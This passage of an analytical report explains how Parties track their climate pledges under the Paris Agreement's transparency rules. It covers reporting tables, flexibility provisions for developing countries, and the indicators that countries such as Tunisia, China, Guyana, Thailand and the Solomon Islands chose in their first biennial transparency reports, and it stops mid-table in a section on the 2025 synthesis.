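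In table 5, outside the structured summary, a Party lists its policies and estimates, "to the extent possible", the tonnes of emissions that each has saved and is expected to save. A Party that pledges to buy electric buses can track the pledge in its own unit in table 4 and still give an estimate in tonnes in table 5. Other tables cover projections of emissions and key indicators.

A Party can describe its pledge in a table under paragraph 64, but tables are mandatory only from paragraph 65 onward. It may therefore put its indicators in tables and describe the pledge only in the text of the report. It may also delete rows that do not apply to its pledge from the first four tables. A missing row can mean either that the matter is irrelevant or that the government omitted something it should have reported, and the reader has to check the pledge to find out which.

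### Prose in place of tables

One dispute in the negotiations before Glasgow was whether a Party could report its progress in prose instead of filling in the tables. Paragraph 79 of the 2018 rules requires Parties to report "in a narrative and common tabular format, as applicable". This could mean that every Party must use both formats, or that each Party may use whichever suits its pledge.

Countries have a reasonable case for reporting in prose when the indicator is qualitative. If a government tracks the progress of a forestry law, columns for a unit, a yearly value and a target level will stay mostly empty, and an empty table makes a country look as if it has something to hide. Paragraph 79 says that the tables should accommodate all types of pledge. But anyone comparing a hundred reports needs the same item in the same cell each time. Prose also makes it much easier to leave out the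 reference point without anyone noticing.

The decision settled the matter in paragraph 4, where governments reaffirm paragraph 79, including the words "as applicable", and note that a Party may complement the tables with other formats. The same wording was already in UNFCCC's *Draft CMA decision on methodological issues under the Paris Agreement* (2021), which the conference president proposed on the morning of 13 November, the last day of the conference.

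"Complement" suggests that prose adds to the tables rather than replaces them. Another clause of the decision supports this reading, since it let Parties file their tables late if the secretariat's software was late but still required them to file. Yet governments did not delete "as applicable", and the secretariat has not treated prose as forbidden. In its course, the UNFCCC teaches reviewers that Parties can use a narrative format for the mandatory items, and that most should be expected to use table 4. Tables are therefore the strong default, but a government determined to write prose can still argue that the rules allow it.

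### How traded emission cuts enter

Negotiators have a name for the emission cuts that countries trade under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement: internationally transferred mitigation outcomes. The seller adds back what it sold, to avoid double counting, and the buyer subtracts what it uses:

adjusted balance = emissions covered by the pledge + cuts sold − cuts bought and used

For example, if a country emits 100 million tonnes in the sectors its pledge covers, sells 6 million tonnes of cuts and uses 2 million that it bought, its balance is 104 million tonnes. It uses this figure to judge whether it has met its target. It reports all of this in table 4, which has rows for the covered emissions, the quantities sold and used each year, the running totals and the balance. A seller must also enter cuts it has authorized for international purposes other than a country's pledge.

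A country with a target for a single year could sell all its emission cuts in earlier years and have nothing to add back to its emissions in the target year. One permitted method is to average its sales over the period. If the country sells 20 million tonnes of cuts in 2025 and none in any other year, the average over 2021 to 2030 is 2 million tonnes a year, so it adds 2 million tonnes to its 2030 emissions. The alternative is to publish a path of emissions for the whole period and account against that.

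The trading rules were under negotiation at the same conference, and the tables could not be finished until those rules were settled. The draft of 13 November still had placeholders for the number of the trading decision. It also had two versions of the progress table, a long one for Parties that trade and a short one for those that do not. The final decision merged them into table 4, in which trading Parties fill in extra rows.

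Countries may trade in units other than tonnes, such as kilowatt hours of renewable electricity, if the unit is consistent with their pledges. Table 4 then has a row for the adjusted indicator, but it also requires an annual emissions balance. A country can choose its own unit when it tracks only its own pledge, but governments wanted tonnes as well when another country relies on the figure.

### Tunisia's entry

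Tunisia's entry is a convenient one to follow through the tables, because its indicator needs only two statistics. It tracks emissions per unit of GDP, with 2010 as the base year and 2030 as the target year. In 2010 the country emitted 35,518 thousand tonnes and had a GDP of 63,055 million dinars:

reference point = 35,518 ÷ 63,055 = 0.563

The unit is thousands of tonnes per million dinars, which is the same as tonnes per thousand dinars. The target is a cut of 27 per cent:

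target level = 0.563 × (1 − 0.27) = 0.411

Laid out in the columns of table 4, the entry looks like this:

| Column | Value |
|---|---|
| Unit | Tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per thousand dinars of GDP |
| Reference point (2010) | 0.563 |
| Latest value (2023) | 0.453 |
| Target level | 0.411 |
| Target year | 2030 |
| Change since the reference point | −19.5% |

Paragraph 69 requires only the comparison in the last row, which shows a cut of about 20 per cent. With the target level, one can also use the progress formula. The indicator had fallen by 0.110 of the required 0.152, or about 72 per cent. Thirteen of the twenty years, or 65 per cent, had passed, so Tunisia was slightly ahead of an even pace.

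An indicator of this type is sound only if GDP is in constant prices, because inflation alone would otherwise make the ratio fall. Table 2 is the place to define the price basis. The target also does not fix Tunisia's total emissions. At a ratio of 0.411, total emissions would be above their 2010 level if the economy had grown by more than 37 per cent over the twenty years.

Table 1 has a row for updates, and here Tunisia's entry illustrates the most awkward feature of paragraph 67. The reference point was originally 0.555. A recalculation raised it to 0.563, and because the target is a percentage of the reference point, the permitted level for 2030 rose as well:

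| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reference point, 2010 | 0.555 | 0.563 |
| Target level, 2030 (27% lower) | 0.405 | 0.411 |
| Permitted emissions in 2030 if GDP were 90,000 million dinars | 36.5 million tonnes | 37.0 million tonnes |

*The GDP figure is invented for illustration.*

Tunisia's promise is still a cut of 27 per cent, but in the example the country could now emit about half a million tonnes more and still meet it. This need not mean that the target has become easier. If better methods raised the estimates for every year by the same 1.4 per cent, the 2023 value would have been about 0.447 under the old methods. That is also 19.5 per cent below the old reference point, so Tunisia's progress would be unchanged.

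If the correction changed the 2010 figure but not those for recent years, it would have added a percentage point of progress without any change in Tunisia's current emissions, because the 2023 value of 0.453 is only 18.4 per cent below the old reference point. It would also have shortened the remaining distance to the target from 0.048 to 0.042.

Table 4 shows only the values after the revision, so a reader needs the inventory report to tell these two cases apart. In that report, the rules require a Party to recalculate every year of the series, give its reasons and state the effect on the trend. A revision to GDP could have the same effect on the indicator, but the inventory's section on recalculations would not record it.

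## Flexibility for developing countries

When a country changes how it estimates emissions, the rules require it to recalculate them for every year since 1990. This takes trained statisticians and old records, and many governments have few of either. Article 13 of the Paris Agreement therefore lets developing countries that need flexibility "in the light of their capacities" follow a lighter version of certain reporting rules. Yu and colleagues describe this as a compromise in the long dispute over separate rules.

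### How a country claims flexibility

Paragraphs 4 to 6 of the UNFCCC's reporting rules set out how developing countries can claim flexibility. A country can use it only where a rule offers a less demanding version, but the country alone decides whether it needs that version. No income or emissions limit applies, so Brazil and India can claim the same flexibility as Bhutan.

A country that uses flexibility must name the provision, explain briefly what capacity it lacks, and give its own estimate of when that capacity will have improved. Expert reviewers may not question whether the country needs the flexibility, whether it could have met the full rule, or whether its estimate is reasonable.

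The least developed countries (a UN category of very poor states) and small island developing states have much more freedom. Paragraph 11 lets them submit the contents of the report "at their discretion", without naming a provision, a constraint or a date. In a background paper on the new reports, UNFCCC (2022) takes this to mean that they may file their first reports later. The wording arguably also lets them choose what to submit.

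Developing countries can also claim flexibility during the review. For example, they may take three months instead of one to comment on the reviewers' draft, and may choose a review held elsewhere instead of a visit from the reviewers.

### The twelve provisions

Twelve reporting provisions have a lighter version for developing countries. The UNFCCC's *Compilation of examples of the application of flexibility provisions* (2026), written by an expert group that advises these countries, lists eight on the greenhouse gas inventory and four on policies and projections.

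| Paragraph | Full rule | With flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Key categories make up 95% of emissions | At least 85% |
| 29 | Uncertainty in numbers for every category | Discussion in words for key categories, where data are lacking |
| 32 | May omit a source below 0.05% of national emissions or 500 kt, whichever is lower; all omitted sources together below 0.1% | 0.1% or 1,000 kt, whichever is lower; together below 0.2% |
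| 34 | Quality-control plan for the inventory | Encouraged |
| 35 | Quality checks under that plan | Encouraged |
| 48 | Seven gases | Carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, plus any other gas that the pledge or a traded cut covers or that the country has reported before |
| 57 | Every year since 1990 | The pledge's reference year and every year from 2020 |
| 58 | Latest year no more than two years old | Three years old |
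| 85 | Tonnes saved by each policy, to the extent possible | Encouraged |
| 92 | Projections of emissions | Encouraged |
| 95 | Projections to at least 15 years beyond the next year ending in 0 or 5 | To the end of the pledge |
| 102 | Projections in full detail | Simpler method or narrower coverage |

*kt = thousand tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The percentages in paragraph 32 exclude land use.*

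A key category is a source of emissions, or a type of removal, that is large enough that a country should use its best methods to estimate it. Statisticians add up the categories, starting with the largest, until the total reaches a threshold. Suppose a country's ten categories account for 40, 20, 12, 8, 6, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2 per cent of the total. The first five are enough to pass 85 per cent, but it takes eight to pass 95 per cent. The flexibility to use 85 per cent therefore takes three categories off the list. They stay in the inventory, but the country has less reason to improve its estimates for them.

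Paragraph 32 lets countries omit sources too small to be worth estimating. A country that emits 100 million tonnes a year may normally omit a source below 50,000 tonnes, or below 100,000 tonnes with flexibility. The fixed limits of 500,000 tonnes and, with flexibility, 1 million tonnes affect only countries that emit more than a billion tonnes a year, because they equal 0.05 and 0.1 per cent of a billion tonnes. Even with flexibility, a country's omitted sources must total less than 0.2 per cent of its emissions, which is well within the uncertainty of most inventories.

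Other conditions protect the tracking of pledges. A country that leaves out some gases must still report those in its pledge, and one that skips most years before 2020 must still report its reference year. An outsider can therefore put the reference-year and latest values into the progress formula, but cannot see how emissions changed in between. India, for example, reported emissions for 2005, 2020, 2021 and 2022. Its annual figures begin in the first year of the pandemic, so a reader can see the rebound but not the trend before it.

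Readers lose more information through flexibility on policies and projections, because a country can skip most of the material. If it has pledged to buy electric buses, the estimate of tonnes saved may be the only link between its pledge and its emissions, and paragraph 85 allows it to leave that estimate out. A country that does publish projections may end them in the final year of its pledge, which for reports filed in 2024 was usually 2030 rather than 2040.

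### The notation FX

At Glasgow, governments added the code FX, for flexibility, to the reporting tables. A country can enter FX in place of a figure where it has used a flexibility provision, and it explains in a box with the table how it applied the provision. It may collapse any row or column that contains only FX. The older code NE, for "not estimated", shows only that a figure is missing, while FX also shows that the country is claiming a lack of capacity.

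PATPA's *Flexibility and improvement in BTR2* (2026), a set of workshop slides from a partnership that helps officials prepare these reports, lists two more places to look for a country's use of flexibility. These are the flexibility chapter in the report's standard outline and the inventory tables, which include a summary of the provisions used.

### No lighter rules for indicators

None of the twelve provisions covers the choice of indicators or the comparison with the reference point. Paragraphs 65 to 79 of the rules contain no flexibility clause, so developing countries must meet these requirements in full, as developed countries must. The code FX therefore has no clear basis in that part of the report, although some countries used it for indicators. The least developed countries and small island states are the exception, because their discretion also covers the information on pledges.

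Negotiators may have seen no need for a lighter rule on indicators, since a country that picks its own can pick one it is able to measure. But designing an indicator takes work, and a small ministry might have found a ready-made one easier. UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026) reports that many countries rely heavily on foreign consultants, partly because they struggle to track their pledges without standardized indicators. A few countries also said that the cost of collecting the data has to influence which indicator they choose.

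Flexibility also affects indicators indirectly. An indicator measured in tonnes comes from the inventory, so its latest value may be three years old. Paragraph 97 requires projections of key indicators, but a country that skips its projections under paragraph 92 also skips the projections for its indicators.

### Use in the first reports

UNFCCC's 2025 synthesis examined flexibility in the reports of 66 developing countries that had filed by 15 April 2025. Of these, 47 (71 per cent) applied at least one of the twelve flexibility provisions. The figures leave out countries that had not reported by then, which probably include many of those with the least capacity.

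Countries gave no date for improvement in nearly half of the instances in which they applied flexibility, although paragraph 6 requires one. Each instance is one country's use of one provision, so a few countries that used many provisions could account for much of the missing information. Where countries did give a date, it was most often 2025 or their second report, which is due at the end of 2026. Many of those that left out gases aimed for 2028.

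Three cases in UNFCCC's compilation show how differently countries use the same permission:

- Azerbaijan invoked ten of the twelve provisions. It plans to meet the 95 per cent threshold by 2030, but on uncertainty it promises improvement only in "the next BTR cycles, when analytical tools are available". It blames bugs in the IPCC's software for part of the problem.
- Brazil met the full rule on seven of the eight inventory provisions. The exception was nitrogen trifluoride, a gas for which it had no data and which it expects to report in 2028. It left out projections because the government was still checking them, and promised them for its second report.
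- India, which had not reported when the secretariat made its count, gave itself ten years to produce figures for every year since 1990 and five to estimate the future effects of its main policies. It explained that budgets for these schemes change every year and that governments often merge them.

India's list also shows the limits of self-declared flexibility. One of its five entries concerns paragraph 98 of the 2018 rules, on projections by sector and gas, and quotes a flexibility clause that does not appear in that paragraph. Paragraph 102 permits less detailed coverage, so India was probably entitled to provide less detail anyway. Reviewers are not allowed to question a country's use of flexibility that the rules provide, but this protection does not obviously extend to a clause the rules do not contain.

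### What countries lacked and what help they got

In their first reports, countries most often named constraints in institutions, technical skills and data, followed by money, staff and time. Some ministries have no legal power to make other ministries hand over their figures. Many countries still estimate emissions with the IPCC's simplest methods because they lack emission factors of their own. India does this even for road transport, its second-largest source, and says it cannot afford the experiments needed for a better method.

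These problems are harder to solve because many countries depend on a few trained people in one office. When one of them leaves, the office loses much of what it learned from the last report. Language is another obstacle. Azerbaijan plans to translate parts of the IPCC guidelines for local officials, chiefly in agriculture. Small island states object that the reporting software suits large emitters and creates needless work for countries with very low emissions.

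The Paris Agreement says that developing countries shall receive support for reporting. Most of the money comes through the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects, which pays for preparing the reports. A GEF programme called the Capacity-building Initiative for Transparency pays for institutions and skills. Governments also asked the Consultative Group of Experts, the body behind the compilation, to give technical advice, and the secretariat to train officials in the software. The final-day draft of the Glasgow decision, which the UNFCCC published in November 2021, made support for reporting an agenda item at every annual conference. Negotiators were still discussing it in June 2026.

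Developing countries value this help but say it is too small and comes too late. UNFCCC's *Progress, best practices and remaining challenges related to implementing Article 13* (2025) reports that some of them had calculated the cost of their reporting systems and reports and found that the funding fell short. A year later, many countries told the secretariat that GEF applications are long and complicated. India said late GEF money left it less than two years to prepare its first report. Much of the support is also tied to individual projects, so it can pay a consultant to finish one report without keeping a statistician on for the next.

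### Does flexibility strengthen or weaken the system?

Supporters of flexibility argue that it led more countries to take part. While the new regime was taking shape, IDDRI, a Paris policy institute, worried that few developing countries were filing the older biennial update reports, and asked how a stronger system could be built on such low participation. By 5 June 2026, 91 developing countries had filed their first reports under the new system, including 27 least developed countries and small island states, which had no firm deadline. According to PATPA's slides, officials at its 2025 retreat said that flexibility had allowed countries with limited capacity to produce complete reports.

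The figures fit this argument but do not prove it. The older system was, if anything, more lenient towards developing countries, and they still reported late, so leniency can't be the whole explanation. GEF money and a common deadline may have mattered as much, and 19 of the 66 countries in the synthesis used no flexibility. PATPA's *Lessons Learned from first Biennial Transparency Report* (2025) notes that challenges remained particularly large for some countries despite the flexibility provisions. The claim about completeness is easier to accept, because a country that cannot calculate uncertainty can still file a valid report.

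The case against flexibility is that a country grants itself an exemption, for a reason nobody is allowed to check, until a date that it often doesn't give. Such an exemption can easily become permanent. A government whose projections show that it will miss its target also has a reason to claim that it lacks the capacity to publish them, and readers cannot distinguish it from a government that has no modellers. India is one of the world's largest emitters, and its ten years would cover five reports.

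Defenders can reply that the exemptions are narrow and do not affect the indicators or the gases in the pledge. They can also argue that if reviewers judged capacity, a technical check would become an argument about how poor a country is, and some governments would probably stop cooperating. Naming a constraint also helps donors see what to fund. These replies are good for the inventory, where the lighter thresholds change little, but weaker for policies and projections, where a country can omit nearly everything. They also do not excuse countries that name a constraint without setting a date, since paragraph 6 requires both.

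That gap could be closed without limiting a country's right to judge its own needs. The rules stop reviewers from assessing the date a country gives, but do not clearly stop them from noting that it gave none. One country has asked for a manual to help review teams treat flexibility consistently, and that manual would be a natural place to settle whether reviewers may note a missing date.

Governments must carry out their first review of the reporting rules by 2028. Much of the evidence will come from the second reports, which will show whether countries kept the dates they set for themselves. C2ES's *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026), a paper from an American climate think tank, asks how governments can update the rules without reopening negotiations on sensitive issues. Flexibility is surely one of them, so new guidance on missing dates seems more likely than a new paragraph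 6.

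## The indicators countries chose in the first reports

The first biennial transparency reports showed how governments used their freedom to choose their own indicators. Of the 195 Parties, 120 had to file by 31 December 2024. The other 75, the least developed countries and small island states, had no firm deadline.

### Who reported

In *A First Look at Biennial Transparency Reports Under the Paris Agreement* (2025), Lorenz Moosmann of the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, counted 86 reports filed by the deadline. Of the 120 Parties required to file, 73 did so on time, so about four in ten missed the deadline. Reporting experience seems to have helped, since 33 of the 43 Annex I Parties, which had reported in detail for decades, filed on time, compared with 40 of the other 77.

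Moosmann suggests several reasons for the gaps: limited resources, slow approval inside governments, and reporting software that was still changing in December 2024. Twelve more Parties sent only part of what they had to submit, usually an inventory. India sent a report of the older type on the last day. According to Xinhua's *China submits documents on tackling climate change to UN* (2025), China filed a report of the older type and a new one together.

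Countries that produced about 75 per cent of the world's emissions in 2020 had filed 101 reports by 15 April 2025. *Indicators for Tracking NDC Progress* (Leonardi, Romano and Vitullo, 2026), a guide by researchers at Italy's environment institute, gives a total of 117 by December 2025. At least 126 Parties had filed by June 2026, counting 91 developing countries at that date and at least 35 other Parties from the April 2025 count. Roughly a third of Parties had therefore not filed a first report six months before the second was due.

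### One number for most, dozens for a few

The UNFCCC secretariat's 2025 synthesis covers 248 indicators, most of them numerical, from the reports of 79 Parties, counting the European Union once. Sixty Parties chose a single indicator. The other 19 chose between 2 and 37, for a total of 188, an average of about ten each.

A single indicator suits a country with a single emissions target, the most common kind of pledge. Only twelve of the 79 countries had pledges with several targets, so at least seven countries with one target chose more than one indicator. Some added supporting indicators, which track a sector or a policy without measuring the target. The indicators vary widely. Cuba, for example, whose pledge consists of targets and policies for particular sectors, tracks the renewable share of its electricity, newly planted forest, emission cuts on pig farms, and the number of solar heaters,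 LED lights and efficient stoves it has introduced.

The total of 248 depends on the counting method. Brazil's four indicators all measure net emissions, expressed in tonnes and as a percentage cut for each of two target years. Leonardi and colleagues found only 137 indicators in the tables of 92 Parties. More than half covered the whole economy, 30 covered energy and 22 land use. Leonardi and colleagues counted what countries had entered in the first table of the structured summary, while the secretariat also searched the text of reports with missing tables. That may explain part of the difference, but probably not all.

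Leonardi and colleagues also looked separately at the G20, the group of major economies, and found considerable variation in the indicators. They had expected the indicators to be fairly similar because these governments have plenty of statisticians. Lack of capacity can't explain much of the variation, so it must come largely from differences in the pledges and in the choices governments made.

Some of the chosen indicators could still be combined by topic. The Paris Agreement's first global stocktake, an assessment of collective progress held every five years, called on countries to triple the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030. According to the OECD working paper *Early insights from biennial transparency reports (BTRs)*, few of the first reports mention the stocktake's energy goals, but many contain indicators that could track them.

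### The European Union: one total in the target's own unit

The European Union tracks one indicator, its total net emissions in a year, which is the same quantity it promised to cut by at least 55 per cent from 1990 to 2030 without buying cuts abroad. UNFCCC's compilation of indicators lists the Union's emissions as 4,699 million tonnes in 1990 and 3,205 million in 2022, with a target of 2,115 million. The Union had therefore made 58 per cent of the promised cut by 2022. Its emissions fell by an average of 47 million tonnes a year between 1990 and 2022, and they have to fall by an average of 136 million a year between 2022 and 2030 to meet the target.

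The Union's target and its own projection use the same unit, so readers can compare them directly. The projection for 2030 is 2,281 million tonnes, or 51.5 per cent below the 1990 level, which is 167 million tonnes above the target. Moosmann also concluded that the Union would need additional measures.

A single total doesn't show readers why emissions changed, since a recession or a mild winter lowers it just as a new wind farm does. But reporting one total leaves the Union little room to present a bad result as a good one.

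### China: six indicators and two early successes

China's pledge contains several targets, and its report has an indicator for each.

| Indicator | Latest result | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy-related carbon dioxide per unit of GDP | 50.9% below 2005, in 2021 | 65% below 2005 |
| "Carbon intensity indicator" | 52.5% below 2005, in 2021 | 60% below 2005 |
| Non-fossil share of primary energy | 17.9% | 25% |
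| Wind and solar capacity | About 1,280 gigawatts, October 2024 | 1,200 gigawatts |
| Carbon dioxide from fuel and industrial processes | Not yet peaked | No level; peak before 2030 |
| Timber standing in forests | 19.5 billion cubic metres | 19 billion cubic metres |

The first two rows are separate indicators, not two estimates of the same thing. China defines the one that fell by 52.5 per cent in a different part of its report from the other five, and gives it a target of 60 per cent, whereas the national pledge is for over 65 per cent. It may cover only part of the country, such as Hong Kong or Macao, though the entry does not confirm this. Leonardi and colleagues leave it out, listing five indicators for China. Xinhua gave one figure for the country, a fall of "more than 50 percent". The figure to compare with the pledge is therefore 50.9 per cent.

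Even that number is awkward to use. The compilation gives a reference value of 100 per cent, a latest value of 49.1 per cent and a target of 65 per cent. The first two are levels relative to 2005, but the third is the size of the cut, so the matching level would be 35 per cent. Putting the three values into the progress formula unchanged gives 1.45, which would mean China had far overshot its target. Using 35 instead of 65 gives 0.78, which is still ahead of an even pace, since 16 of the 25 years had passed by 2021.

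Outsiders can check the emissions indicator more easily. The inventory in the Government of China's *The People's Republic of China First Biennial Transparency Report on Climate Change* lists carbon dioxide from energy and from industrial processes separately. The two add up to 11,193 million tonnes in 2020, which matches the indicator table, and 11,619 million in 2021, a rise of 3.8 per cent. The environmental news site Dialogue Earth reported the rise under the headline *China's carbon peak yet to come*.

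The inventory also shows that China's carbon dioxide emissions from energy rose by 75 per cent between 2005 and 2021, while carbon per unit of GDP halved. If the intensity figure is right, the economy must have grown to about three and a half times its 2005 size. Until emissions peak, China's pledge concerns carbon intensity, the more favourable of the two measures.

China passed its targets for wind and solar capacity and for timber about six years early. Building that capacity is an achievement, but the two indicators are no longer useful for tracking progress, because they will show success in every report until the government raises the targets, almost whatever happens to emissions. To its credit, China published the unfavourable indicator beside the favourable ones.

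### Guyana: opposite verdicts on the same fuel

Guyana's pledge consists of policies, so it has no emissions total to track. Guyana promised more renewable energy, lower energy consumption, greater efficiency and sustainable forest management, and chose six indicators.

| Indicator | Value in 2022 | Target for 2025 | Guyana's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy supply | 7,864 terajoules | 12,602 | Decreased |
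| Fossil energy consumption | 48,391 terajoules | 44,720 | Increased |
| Fossil energy per million dollars of GDP | 3.39 terajoules | 10.06 | On track |
| Share of forestry staff who monitor in the field | 50% | 50% | On track |
| Forest cover | 82.98% of territory | 85.82% | Deforestation remains low |
| Number of staff who monitor in the field | 194 | 209 | None on progress |

The second and third rows use the same fuel statistics. Between 2016 and 2022 Guyana burnt 8.2 per cent more fossil energy, while its GDP grew by 221 per cent after it began to produce offshore oil. Fossil energy per dollar of GDP therefore fell by two thirds. Total use shows Guyana moving away from its promise to use less energy, while use per dollar shows success on efficiency. Both measures are correct, but the fall in energy per dollar reflects the oil boom far more than any energy policy.

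The 2025 targets in these two rows are also odd because they match the 2016 values, which, calculated from the growth rates, were about 44,720 terajoules and 10.06 terajoules per million dollars. Either Guyana aims only to hold both at their starting levels, which would require no improvement in efficiency and hardly matches a promise of reductions, or somebody entered the starting values in the wrong column.

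The renewable indicator may instead make Guyana look worse than it is. Renewable supply fell mainly because the country produced less sugarcane, whose residue it burns for energy. Guyana had no data for solar, wind or hydropower, so new solar panels could not raise the figure.

The two staffing indicators measure effort. Guyana assumes that a larger share of staff in the field means better forest management, which is plausible, but a ministry could also raise the share by dismissing office workers. With 194 of about 388 staff in the field, cutting half of the office staff would raise the share from 50 to 67 per cent without adding any inspectors. The number of inspectors, which Guyana also reports, is harder to improve in this way. Forest cover is a better indicator than either because it is what the inspectors are meant to protect.

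### Thailand and Andorra: which year's baseline

Thailand and Andorra both pledged a cut from a baseline scenario. Thailand's unconditional target for 2030 is 30 per cent below a projected 555 million tonnes, which leaves 388.5 million. It emitted 385.9 million tonnes in 2022, which it reports as 30.46 per cent below the baseline. By this measure, Thailand met its 2030 target eight years early.

But 555 million tonnes is the baseline for 2030. Baselines usually rise, so most countries can report a large reduction by comparing today's emissions with a baseline projected for years ahead. The invented country in the first section was 4 per cent below its 2022 baseline and 29 per cent below its 2030 baseline, but only the 4 per cent could reflect its government's actions.

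Thailand's entry does show that its emissions in 2022 were below the level permitted for 2030. Thailand will keep its promise if they do not rise, but they could easily rise above that level, since 2022 came soon after the pandemic and the margin is under 1 per cent. The entry also calls the indicator "amount of GHG emission reduction" but gives the level of emissions, so a careless reader might conclude that Thailand had cut 386 million tonnes.

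Andorra compared its 2021 emissions with its baseline for the same year. Its net emissions were 230.74 thousand tonnes, 42.5 per cent below that baseline. Thailand's method would have compared them with Andorra's 2030 baseline of 449.44 thousand tonnes and given a reduction of 48.7 per cent. Andorra also stated that its emissions were still 14.1 per cent above the target level. Its baseline is open to question because the government partly revised it after a new forest survey, but the government disclosed and explained the revision.

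### The Solomon Islands: a new base year figure

The Solomon Islands pledged to cut emissions, excluding forests, to 14 per cent below their 2015 level by 2025 and 33 per cent below it by 2030. The 2015 level was earlier estimated at 779.73 thousand tonnes, but the government recalculated it for its first transparency report as 519.02 thousand, a third lower. Emissions in 2022 were 576.83 thousand tonnes, 11 per cent above the recalculated 2015 level.

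Measured against the old base, the same figure would look like a cut of 26 per cent, well past the target for 2025. That apparent success was never real, because the comparison would mix two methods. The Government of Solomon Islands' *Solomon Islands First Biennial Update Report* (2024) gave far higher emissions for recent years as well than the government's *Solomon Island's First Biennial Transparency Report* (2025).

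| Year | Earlier estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 779.73 | 519.02 |
| 2019 | 862.23 | 619.17 |
| 2020 | 890.61 | 640.22 |
| 2022 | None | 576.83 |

*Thousand tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, without forests and other land use.*

Both the earlier and the new estimates rise from 2015 to 2020. No earlier estimate exists for 2022, but if the old method had overstated that year by the same proportion as 2020, it would have given about 802 thousand tonnes, roughly 3 per cent above the old base. This assumes that the old figure for 2015 came from a similar method, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But a cut of 26 per cent appears only if one subtracts a new figure from an old one. Tunisia's recalculation raised the same problem on a much smaller scale.

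The Solomon Islands made its pledge harder to keep by choosing 2015 as the base year, when emissions dipped, and by leaving out forests. Measured from 2013, when emissions were 596 thousand tonnes, the government could have reported a cut of 3 per cent. The country's forests absorb about 55 times what the rest of its economy emits, so an indicator that included them would have shown net emissions of minus 31 million tonnes. Bhutan, another heavily forested country, tracks net emissions because its pledge is to remain carbon neutral. The Solomon Islands chose a measure on which it could fail, and the government has reported that the country is behind on its milestones.

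The indicator table gives a less frank account than the prose. For emissions, it has only the flexibility code FX in place of a verdict. Two of the four indicators, on renewable electricity and energy efficiency, have no recent value. The only positive verdict, "Significant progress has been made", is for access to electricity, which rose from about 69 to 76 per cent of the population. Access matters a great deal to the people who gain it, but it is the indicator with the weakest link to emissions.

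### What makes a choice sound or flattering

Leonardi and colleagues advise governments to choose indicators that are measurable, relevant, feasible and consistent with the national inventory. This advice is sensible, but it would not have prevented most of the problems described here, which come from the value that a government compares the indicator with. Thailand's emissions figure, for example, meets all four criteria.

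Two more entries in the compilation support this. South Africa promised to keep its emissions in 2030 between 350 and 420 million tonnes. Its table gives only the upper end, the easiest to meet, as the target. Emissions in 2022 were 394.3 million tonnes, so the country is listed as "on track", although that is 13 per cent above the lower end. The label is fair, because any figure in the range keeps the promise. Brazil's entry gives 2020 as the most recent year, with emissions 28.8 per cent below 2005. The explanation further down includes a figure for 2022, when emissions were only 20.4 per cent below 2005. That puts Brazil 38 per cent of the way to its 2030 target, compared with 54 per cent using the 2020 figure.

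A sound comparison uses the same method for both values and, for a baseline, the same year. It also needs a target level that the country had not already reached when it made the pledge. The first condition can easily fail even without a change to the inventory. Uzbekistan's entry gives 2010 emissions per dollar of GDP as 4.28 kilograms in one row and 2.85 in another, mainly because one row uses 2011 dollars and the other 2015 dollars. The 2022 value, 1.69, is 61 per cent below the first figure and 41 per cent below the second, and only the reduction calculated in matching dollars can be right.

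The choice of indicator matters when the indicator can improve even though the policy behind it fails. Fossil energy per dollar is the clearest example here, followed closely by the share of forestry staff in the field. A useful test is whether the number would get worse if the government did nothing more about climate change. The European Union's total emissions probably would in a growing economy, whereas Guyana's energy per dollar would have fallen anyway.

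None of this proves that any government tried to make itself look good. An official filling in dozens of cells for the first time can easily enter a reduction where the form needs a level, and Guyana's renewable indicator made the country look worse. But a government that picks its indicator while writing the report already knows how each option will make it look, whereas one that names its indicator in the pledge is bound by that choice, as the European Union is and as China is for most of its targets. Leonardi and colleagues stress consistency between pledge and report, which is probably the best protection available, since reviewers do not judge whether an indicator is adequate.

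### The case for national choice

A compulsory emissions total would be a misleading measure of progress for Guyana and Cuba, as it would for India, because neither has pledged to limit its total emissions. Self-chosen indicators can also show what an emissions inventory can't, such as whether Guyana has built the renewable supply it promised or Cuba has replaced its old stoves.

Leonardi and colleagues also argue that indicators are most useful to the government that collects them. A ministry can use its own figures to notice a failing policy, settle who is responsible and keep a programme going after an election. It is more likely to do this with data its officials already collect and understand than with a measure designed in Bonn, where the secretariat is based. For example, electricity access in the Solomon Islands is a poor measure of climate policy, but ministers there have good reason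 to follow it.

Countries also chose some of the strictest reporting themselves. Andorra used the less favorable baseline and the Solomon Islands left out its forests, though neither was required to.

These arguments support a country's freedom to choose what it measures, but they give much less support to its freedom to choose what it compares the measure with. Countries could keep all their indicators under a rule that a baseline must be for the same year as the emissions, or that all values must come from one method. Thailand would need to add one row to a table, with the baseline for 2022. Until it publishes that number, outsiders can see that its emissions are low enough for 2030, but not how much of the 30 per cent is the result of its policies.

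## What the 2025 synthesis could and could not conclude

In the first transparency reports, Cuba counted efficient stoves, the European Union counted tonnes of greenhouse gases and China counted cubic metres of timber. The UN climate secretariat had to combine these reports into one synthesis, which it published in October 2025, ten days before that year's climate conference in Belém, Brazil. Because the units could not be added together, the secretariat assessed whether each country had moved closer to its own target.

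The secretariat's scale shows whether a country is nearer to its target than when it started. This comparison works in any unit, whether stoves or tonnes, but it leaves out the size of the remaining gap. By 2022 the European Union had made 58 per cent of its promised cut, with 80 per cent of the time between its base year and its target year gone. By 2023 Tunisia had made 72 per cent of its cut, with 65 per cent of the time gone. Both are nearer to their targets, so they look alike on the scale.

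### The test for each type of pledge

The secretariat first checked whether each indicator was between the reference point and the target level, beyond the target level, or on the wrong side of the reference point. It also checked whether the indicator had moved towards or away from the target during the reporting period, which for most countries was 2021 and 2022.

The synthesis does not state which of these comparisons decided the verdict. The secretariat reports that it saw no indicator on the wrong side of its reference point, but also that seven countries with base-year pledges had moved away from their targets. Unless one of these statements is a mistake, the seven countries' emissions were still below their base year but rose during the reporting period. One year of rising emissions could then give a country 30 per cent below its base year a worse verdict than a country 2 per cent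 below its own.

The tests differed by type of pledge:

| Type of pledge | What the secretariat compared | What counted as progress |
|---|---|---|
| Cut from a base year | Emissions with the base year and the target | Smaller distance to the target |
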